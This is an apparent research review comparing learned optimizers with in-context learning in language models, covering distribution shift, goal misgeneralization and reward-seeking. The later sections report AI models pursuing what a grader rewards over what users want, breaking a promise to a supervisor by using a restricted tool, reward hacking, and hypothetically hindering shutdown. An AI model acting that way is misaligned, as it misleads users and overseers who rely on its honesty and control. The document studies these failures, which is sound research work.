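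Their fine-tuning experiments produced something like the meta-overfitting of learned optimizers. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on one family of smooth curves moved its errors on new curves closer to the ideal learner's. After supervised fine-tuning, however, its predictions on jagged curves tended to fit those curves less well than before, by a measure based on how probable each prediction was. Reinforcement learning on the same smooth curves improved the predictions on both kinds. Both methods used equally varied curves, so the training method evidently matters too.

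### Strings, mazes and vending machines

de Wynter's tests are harder to solve by interpolating between examples. They use nine synthetic tasks, such as deciding whether a string of ones and zeros has an even number of zeros, checking a route through a maze, and working out the balance in a vending machine after a series of purchases. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, all of them now old, and none of them trained to reason at length before answering.

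More examples usually helped, and average accuracy was highest with 50 to 100, many more than people normally put in a prompt. On one task, spotting a fixed pattern in a string, the four models averaged 94%. The best possible score was about 95%, because de Wynter had deliberately mislabelled 5% of the data. The clearest case of stagnation in these studies was the vending-machine balance task, where the best average was 16% and adding examples made almost no difference.

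The table compares the models with the best of three simple methods: a decision tree, nearest neighbours and a small neural network. The second column is an average over models, using the prompt style and number of examples that worked best overall. For reversal and the stack, this average leaves out models that failed to give usable output.

| Task | Average of the models | Best single model | Best simple method |
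|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of zeros | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Pattern in a string | 94% | 96% | 87% |
| Reversed string | 61% | 77% | 72% |
| Operations on a stack | 73% | 92% | 72% |
| Checking a vending-machine balance | 81% | 94% | 84% |

The simple methods beat the average of the models on three of these five tasks, and they beat the best model on one. This resembles the loss of advantage in learned optimizers, but the simple methods had 2,000 training examples, while the language models saw at most 100. A fairer conclusion is that the best models did surprisingly well with so little data, and that their performance varied a lot between tasks of similar difficulty. For example, a very simple machine that reads its input once and remembers only its current state can both spot the pattern and check a route through a maze. The models averaged 94% on the pattern task and 63% on the maze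 task.

de Wynter also changed how the test items differed from the examples in the prompt. The generator's probabilities shifted by up to 0.85, and accuracy declined in every model as the shift grew. The decline was fairly gentle, with an average fitted slope of −0.6. It was steepest, at −1.4, when the prompt asked the model to write out its reasoning.

A language model has two training distributions, the text that shaped its weights and the examples in its prompt. de Wynter measured a gap between the prompt and the query. Learned optimizers break under a different shift, when they are given an unfamiliar task, and the equivalent for a language model would be a prompt unlike anything in its training text. Every conventional method in the comparison also got worse as the gap between prompt and query grew, except on the task of counting zeros, so the decline is not evidence of a weakness specific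 to inner learning algorithms.

Two variations suggest that the models both learned from the examples and relied on prior knowledge. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy started low but nearly reached its level with the original instructions as more examples were added, so the models must have inferred the task from the examples. In the other variation, every example in GPT-4o's prompt had the label "no". A method that learned only from those examples would always answer "no" and be right about half the time on the balanced test sets. GPT-4o instead had a higher average accuracy than with ordinary examples, though its results varied more. It was probably relying on the instructions and on prior knowledge of these well-known puzzles.

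### Learning a map and failing to use it

A model can also learn something from a prompt and then fail to apply it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned an unrelated word to each square of a grid and gave models a long random walk through the grid, written as the list of words along the way. Because the words were assigned arbitrarily, a model could learn that "city" is next to "wing" only from the walk.

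Three sizes of Gemma 3 and a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model generally discovered the layout of the grid. As the walk got longer, their activations for neighbouring squares became more alike, until distances between activations resembled distances on the grid. The models usually chose a possible next square when they had to continue the walk immediately, but their accuracy dropped sharply when the walk was part of a user's message and they had to reply with the next word. The activations reflected the grid equally well in both cases.

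In a second task, the models saw the walk, then about ten examples of a hidden rule, such as "give the word two squares down", and then a new word to apply the rule to. The open models reached about 40% on a four-by-four grid and did poorly elsewhere. When Lepori and colleagues replaced the walk with a list of the words and their coordinates, some of the models scored above 75%. These models could therefore learn the rule from examples when they were given the map, but not when they had to work it out from the walk and then use it.

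GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with smaller versions of each, did better when the words lay along a line than on grids, where their accuracy fell sharply. The two Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt stated the coordinates, so their difficulty wasn't in learning the rule either. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually recognized a grid of the right size, but the test didn't check whether they had put each word in the right place. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

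Even with a longer walk of 1,500 steps, which gave them more evidence, most of the open models still failed at both tasks. In a learned optimizer, this would count as stagnation, but the reason here is different. A stagnating optimizer has stopped reducing the loss, while these models had made progress on the map and could not use it for anything else. A learned optimizer has no equivalent failure, because its weights are already the finished product.

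In a few cases, the representation itself got worse. OLMo 2 quickly formed a representation of a line of 16 words, but it collapsed much later in the same prompt. Of the results here, this most resembles an optimizer that makes good progress and then loses it as the run continues. But it happened with only some combinations of model and layout, so it may have more to do with how a particular model handles repeated words than with an unstable learning procedure.

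### Training a language model to learn from examples

The models discussed so far picked up in-context learning as a by-product of predicting text. *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a case much closer to a learned optimizer. The researchers took Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, and trained it further with MetaICL, an existing method that trains a model to learn from examples across many tasks. The training tasks came from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of problems for language models.

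| Test | Qwen3-4B before | After MetaICL |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench tasks like those in training | 29.3% | 32.0% |
| BIG-Bench tasks unlike those in training | 53.3% | 28.7% |
| MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems | 63.1% | 16.8% |
| StrategyQA, questions that need several steps | 70.0% | 59.0% |
| ReClor, logical reading comprehension | 83.6% | 72.0% |

After MetaICL training, the model got slightly better on familiar tasks and much worse on everything else. The optimizers that Metz and colleagues meta-trained on pictures of clothing showed the same pattern. The result also shows that meta-training can damage a learning ability that a model already had. Performance in mathematics fell so much that there was probably another cause as well. For example, the model may have learned to answer immediately, without working through the problem.

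Wang and colleagues' own method did much better, reaching 63.0% accuracy on the unlike tasks. One copy of the model reads the examples and writes down a rule without seeing the question. A second copy, whose weights stay fixed, then applies the rule. Reinforcement learning rewards the first copy when the second answers correctly. Without the separation between the two copies, the same approach reached only 40.3%. The separation constrains the learning procedure, because the rule has to work on questions that the first copy hasn't seen.

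That fits the structure view, in which a constraint improves robustness with the same training data. But the constraint isn't enough by itself. Without extra training, asking the model to write a rule first lowered its accuracy on the unlike tasks from 53.3% to 38.3%. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 73.7% to 61.7%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 84.0% to 78.7%. The models were better at using examples than at stating what the examples had in common.

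### Why the outputs don't blow up

A learned optimizer's updates can be any size unless its designers add a limit. A language model outputs probabilities over a fixed vocabulary, and these always add up to one, so the worst it can do on a yes-or-no question is choose the wrong answer with complete confidence. It can still give a number that is wrong by a factor of a million by writing six extra digits, but that does not require an error to grow step by step.

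The absence of divergence is weak evidence that the learning algorithm inside a language model is stable. The same fault that makes a learned optimizer's loss explode might reduce a language model's accuracy to chance, or make it answer confidently while ignoring the examples in its prompt. Researchers can't tell from the output which kind of fault caused it.

Errors can still build up when a model writes out its reasoning and rereads it, since an early mistake may spread through thousands of later tokens. De Wynter found that written reasoning was the most sensitive to shift, which is consistent with this, but attributes the sensitivity to worked examples tying the model more closely to the kind of item they show. When Lepori and colleagues removed the reasoning from Gemini 2.5, the Pro model did worse, but the smaller Flash model sometimes did substantially better. Neither experiment tracked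 whether an error grew as the reasoning continued.

These studies also don't test prompts longer than any in training, the closest equivalent of running an optimizer past its horizon. De Wynter's prompts had up to 100 examples, Bigelow and colleagues' up to 128, and Lepori and colleagues' walks had about 1,500 steps. Current models accept far longer inputs. VeLO lost its advantage only as its runs approached the longest in meta-training, so good results on comparatively short prompts don't rule out the same problem in a language model.

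### Unknown training data

For learned optimizers, "out of distribution" has a clear meaning because the researchers chose the meta-training tasks and can list them. The companies behind most leading language models don't publish their training text, and even with the full text, it would be hard to say which tasks it contains.

The term "out-of-distribution" can be misleading. Wang and colleagues apply it to tasks unlike those used in their own extra training, which makes sense only for models that received that training. Before any extra training, Qwen3-4B scored 29.3% on the "in-distribution" tasks and 53.3% on the "out-of-distribution" ones, and two other small models also found the second group easier. GPT-5 scored 80.3% on the first group and 73.7% on the second, but this small drop isn't evidence of fragility, because BIG-Bench has been public since 2022 and both groups of tasks may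 have been in GPT-5's training data.

Defenders of the breadth view can blame any failure on gaps in the model's training data, and defenders of the weak-analogy view can say the model had already seen any task it succeeds at. Checking either claim requires knowing what the training data contained.

Synthetic tasks partly solve the problem. Akata and colleagues drew new curves at random and Lepori and colleagues assigned words to squares at random, so a model can't have memorized the answer. de Wynter's tasks use strings of arbitrary symbols for the same reason. But the type of task may still be familiar, since the internet has many numerical tables, grids and programming exercises about counting zeros. The model could therefore have learned a method from the prompt, or recognized the problem and used a method it already knew. The label experiments have a similar weakness, because the model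 already knows what a good review is.

Open models allow a more direct approach. *Illusion or Algorithm?* uses Pythia, a family of models released with checkpoints from throughout training, to investigate whether in-context learning is memorization or a real algorithm. The training text of Pythia and OLMo 2 is public. Researchers can search this text for a task and use the checkpoints to see when a model becomes able to do it. But a search finds copies and close matches, and a model may also do a task by combining parts that appeared separately in its training text. To call such a task new, researchers would need to know which parts the model can combine. They can work this out for small transformers using the theory for linear rules, but there is no comparable theory for text.

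## Incompetence or competent pursuit of the wrong target

A language model that gives a wrong answer may have lost the skill it needed, or applied that skill to a different task from the one the user had in mind. The difference matters for safety because a system that has lost its skill usually achieves very little, while a skilled system with the wrong aim can still achieve things nobody wants. Nearly all the failures of learned optimizers are of the incompetent kind, but this is only weak reassurance about inner learning algorithms in general, mainly because a language model has to work out its target for itself.

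### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

Hubinger and his co-authors gave the standard argument for expecting skilled failures. Training selects a mesa-optimizer because it scores well on the base objective, but after training the model picks outputs based only on how well they score on its own mesa-objective. If the two objectives agree on all the training data, training can't distinguish between them. The two objectives may disagree on new data, and Hubinger and colleagues expect the model to keep pursuing the mesa-objective, since that is what its search computes. They call such a model pseudo-aligned.

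Their example is an agent trained to find its way through mazes and rewarded for reaching a door. Every door in training happens to be red. In a new maze, the doors are blue, and there are red objects that aren't doors. The agent might go to a blue door, navigate expertly to a red object, or fail to generalize at all and wander around.

In a 2019 forum post, *2-D Robustness*, Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote that paper, treated robustness as having two axes. Capability robustness means staying competent under distribution shift, whatever the goal, and objective robustness means still pursuing the intended goal. An optimizer that diverges when a familiar task runs for longer than usual lacks capability robustness, while the maze agent that heads for red objects lacks objective robustness.

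On this view, more robustness isn't always better. Mikulik argues that we might prefer some systems to be totally confused in new situations rather than competently pursue the wrong objective. A sufficiently capable agent might, for example, hinder people's attempts to shut it down.

Mikulik admits that the two axes have no obvious measure, and commenters on the post doubt that they can be separated at all. A robot with a poor planner may get stuck behind an obstacle, and an observer who assumes that its planner is perfect will conclude that its goal is to be there. One commenter replies that people can often tell the difference in practice, for instance by fine-tuning or prompting the system and seeing whether it then succeeds. That seems right for robots and video games, but it is less clear for language models, where fine-tuning may change both the skill and the target.

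### Running past the coin

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved it to random places. The agents often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They could still dodge enemies and jump over obstacles, so they had kept their skill but had learned something closer to "move right" than "get the coin".

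Langosco and colleagues classified a failure as one of capability if the agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralization if it reached the end of the level without getting the coin.

The agents still picked up many coins, because a coin often lies on their route. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. However, Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss the coin if it ignored coins, and their agents missed it less often than that, so the coin may have influenced their behavior somewhat.

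Training on 100,000 different levels taught the *CoinRun* agent to handle new layouts but didn't correct its target, because the coin was at the right-hand end of every level. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) corrected the target with a much smaller change. They spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level in training, and the agent then went for coins anywhere. So variety can fix a target, but only if it separates the intended target from the accidental one.

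### Where the learned optimizers fall

Most failures of learned optimizers are losses of capability. When a run diverges on a wide network, the optimizer receives the gradient of the user's chosen loss at each step and uses it badly, rather than minimizing some other loss. Many designs can step uphill, so the optimizer isn't strictly forced to follow the gradient. But a network with 197 parameters, whose inputs are all statistics of the current run, has almost no capacity to represent a different objective.

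Two cases look more like a wrong target. The first is short-horizon bias, which *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren et al., 2018) studied on a noisy quadratic loss and on standard datasets. Meta-training on short runs favours learning rates that are too small for long ones. Even with runs of 100 steps, a typical length at the time, the learning rates were too small by multiple orders of magnitude.

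A small example, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose the loss is a valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor:

L = ½(x² + 0.01y²)

Here x is the distance from the middle of the valley, and y is the distance still to go along it. At the start x = 1 and y = 10, so each part adds 0.5 to the loss, for a total of 1. Noise from small batches shifts the apparent middle of the valley at every step by a random amount with a variance of 1.

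With a learning rate of 1, every step jumps to the latest apparent middle, so the x part of the loss stays at about 0.5, while y shrinks by 1% per step. With a learning rate of 0.1, the noise mostly averages out and the x part soon falls to about 0.03, but y shrinks by only 0.1% per step. After 50 steps, the average loss is 0.48 with the small rate and 0.68 with the large one, so meta-training on 50-step runs would favour the small rate. Over 500 steps, the small rate reduces the loss to 0.21, but using the large rate for the first 450 steps and the small one for the last 50 reduces it to 0.03.

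An optimizer with this bias is good at what its meta-training rewarded, which was reaching a low loss quickly, but the user wants a low loss at the end of a long run. Whereas the CoinRun agent acquired its target by accident, this optimizer's designers chose its target when they set the length of the runs used in meta-training. Hubinger and colleagues would call this a failure of outer alignment, a gap between the base objective and what the programmers want. A learning rate that is too small is not evidence of an inner alignment failure, which is a gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

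VeLO is the opposite case. Metz and colleagues meta-trained it only on the loss at the end of each run, so a low loss earlier in the run was not rewarded. Its loss may level off or even rise mid-run, which looks like incompetence to anyone who expects steady progress. If the run then finishes well, VeLO did what its designers wanted. But if a user plans 100,000 steps and has to stop at 75,000, VeLO's updates were aimed at an endpoint the run never reaches, and the user misses the sharp drop in loss that VeLO tends to produce just before the planned end.

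| Failure | Skill | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence on longer runs or wider networks | Lost | Kept |
| VeLO's simulated robot that only stood in place | Lost | Kept |
| Learning rate chosen on short runs | Kept over short runs | A low loss soon, when the user wants a low final loss |
| VeLO run that stops before its planned end | Kept | The loss at a step the run never reaches |
| CoinRun agent | Kept | The end of the level, when the designers wanted the coin |

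In both optimizer cases with a misplaced target, an engineer can find the target in the meta-training setup or the run's settings, whereas no one had written "move right" anywhere in CoinRun.

### Is an incompetent learner harmless?

Learned optimizers lose their skill on unfamiliar tasks but keep their target. If the learning algorithms inside language models do the same, a model in a new situation will perform badly. One could argue that this fragility makes inner learning algorithms safe, because a model that performs badly can't do much damage.

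Unlike a learned optimizer, an in-context learner has no gradient to follow and must infer its target from the examples, so the comparison between them does not extend to the target. In Krishna Kumar's test with flipped labels, a Llama model still gave the true sentiment about half the time. Those answers took skill at judging sentiment, but the correct answer under the flipped rule was the opposite label. The accuracy figure is consistent with both competent work on the wrong task and a failure to learn the flipped rule.

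A cleaner case is the ideal Bayesian learner, which settles on the closest rule inside its training range however many examples contradict that rule. It weighs evidence perfectly but starts from a false assumption about which rules are possible, so more evidence only makes it more confident in the wrong rule. It has no goal of its own. In-context learners can therefore infer competently and still fail without having a goal, and Mikulik's two axes don't separate this kind of failure from the pursuit of a wrong goal.

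Incompetence can also do harm directly. A one-layer transformer that quadruples its answer when its inputs double would be dangerous in a program that calculates drug doses. The commenter who defended Mikulik's distinction says that the planners in real self-driving cars have capability failures, because they search only near their starting guess. A car with the right destination and a bad path can still hit someone. Incompetent systems are safer mainly when they need to do many things right before they can cause damage, or when their failures are obvious, as when a loss diverges. A language model's failures are harder to notice, because its wrong answers often look just like right ones.

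Engineers also work hard to remove fragility. Normalized updates and width corrections made learned optimizers stable on much larger models, which was purely an improvement because the loss was still the right one. The same kind of repair could make an in-context learner more skilled without correcting its misunderstanding. For example, if several rules fit the numbers in a prompt, rescaling the numbers wouldn't help a transformer find out which rule the user meant. A CoinRun agent with better reflexes would reach the end of the level more often, without necessarily collecting more coins. The commenter who mentioned self-driving cars also suggests that capability failures may disappear as models grow, while alignment failures get worse.

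### Models that aim at the grader

Moving the coin was enough to correct the target in CoinRun because designers could easily create levels where the coin was not at the end. Companies now train language models with reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores each attempt. A model could learn to do what the task requires, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. These two strategies are much harder to separate because they produce identical behaviour whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

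Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to pull them apart. The researchers, from the safety lab Apollo Research and from OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on a set of invented documents. In one set, the grader prefers some feature of the output and another authority, such as the user, prefers its opposite. In the other set, the preferences are the other way round. If f is the feature, G the grader and D the other authority, the measure is

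grader gap = rate of f (G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − rate of f (G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

A model that follows the grader has a large positive gap, one that follows the other authority has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap of about zero. Højmark and colleagues didn't rely on stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may disbelieve them or recognize the test. When they tried this, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code in the user's preferred style.

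They applied the method to checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 model with reinforcement learning but no safety training. The first features concerned coding style, such as whether to write a loop or a more compact equivalent. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap tended to grow during the run, while gaps between pairs of other authorities changed comparatively little.

The most worrying result comes from an honesty test in the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without the tool. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time after reading the reverse. For an early checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, so the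 gap grew from 16 points to 78.

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. That is better than no effect, but it means the model's honesty depended on what it thought would score well.

A smaller example is closer to in-context learning. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. It had correctly inferred the grader's target from its context and acted on it. A model too incompetent to interpret the stray data would probably have given the user an odd number.

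These results are not fully general. The trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others, and o3 is an old model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the researcher vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned many ways of cheating on its tasks and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar settings. It showed essentially no other misalignment, and the cheating spread only a little beyond coding. Its training seems to have produced a collection of tricks and a mild tendency to use them, rather than a general aim.

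### Variety can spread the wrong target

If reward-seeking is a target that training can produce, more varied training may make it more likely. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues set out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

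Selection alone can spread a trait that no one meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such traits with the Price equation, which George Price devised in 1970 to describe natural selection. Its selection term is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is how much of the trait an individual has, w is how successfully it reproduces, and the bars mark averages. For a language model, the individuals are its attempts at a task. Suppose half of them mention the grader, and those earn an average reward of 0.8 while the rest earn 0.6. If training reinforces attempts in proportion to their reward, the share that mention the grader rises from 50% to about 57% in one round. It makes no difference whether mentioning the grader helped or merely went along with something that did.

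Variety in training environments favors habits that transfer between them. Suppose 10,000 training attempts are spread over ten environments. A trick that works in only one of them gets about 1,000 attempts of practice. With 1,000 environments it gets about ten, while a habit that transfers can still benefit from all 10,000. An earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, builds a toy model of this in which every attempt either involves reasoning about the reward or relies on skill specific to one environment. In this model, reward-seeking comes to dominate if there are enough different environments, even if it is very rare at the start, though the rarer it is, the more environments that takes.

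The toy model assumes that thinking about reward gives an advantage on average, and that this skill transfers between environments at least as well as more specific skills. It also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a model that thinks about reward, which the post calls unrealistic. One commenter objects that the toy model ignores how hard each skill is to learn. If seeking reward depends on already being good at the task, it may not be worth learning separately. The same commenter notes that arithmetic also transfers widely without being reward-seeking.

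Varied training favours general strategies, which include both reward-seeking and doing what the user asked. The two score the same if the grader is always right, but reward-seeking scores higher when the grader makes mistakes, because a reward-seeking model tracks the grader. Adding environments doesn't remove the ambiguity in either case, because reward comes from the grader in all of them. This is why Højmark and colleagues doubt that a wider training distribution would be enough to remove reward-seeking.

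This complicates the breadth view. There is good evidence that varied training makes learning algorithms more competent, but that evidence doesn't address which target they pursue. Training in more environments might give a model both a better procedure for learning from its context and a stronger habit of using that procedure to find out what the grader rewards.

### Is fitting a prompt the pursuit of a goal?

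A sceptic can reply that none of this applies to in-context learning itself. A transformer that fits a line to forty points reduces an error without trying to bring anything about. It outputs a number, and whatever it was minimizing disappears when the prompt ends. Hubinger and colleagues were particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and search procedures generalize to the real world. A regression procedure has no plans to carry over, and it can't gain by resisting correction. nostalgebraist's complaint about calling a fixed fitting procedure an "optimizer" applies even more strongly to calling it an agent.

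The reply succeeds for the small transformers. Even when one of them fits the wrong rule very well, it has made a statistical error, and people can treat it as one. Those experiments don't support the worry about hidden goals.

The reply is weaker for a language model that acts. In the broken-promise test, the model's belief about what counted as success determined whether it used a forbidden tool. No one has shown that this required a search through plans. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by how behaviour changes with beliefs, a definition that covers both a model that values reward for its own sake and one that seeks it to protect some other aim. The CoinRun agents may have had only a habit of moving right. A system can therefore pursue the wrong target competently without being a mesa-optimizer.

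Still, the evidence for wrong targets and the evidence about inner learning algorithms come mostly from different experiments. Højmark and colleagues put the beliefs into the weights by fine-tuning, so their main results show what a model does with a belief and give little evidence about how it learns from examples. The odd-number case involves learning from the prompt, but it is a single transcript they selected. Nobody has yet shown that a model works out what a grader rewards using the same procedure it uses to fit labels or curves to the examples in a prompt.
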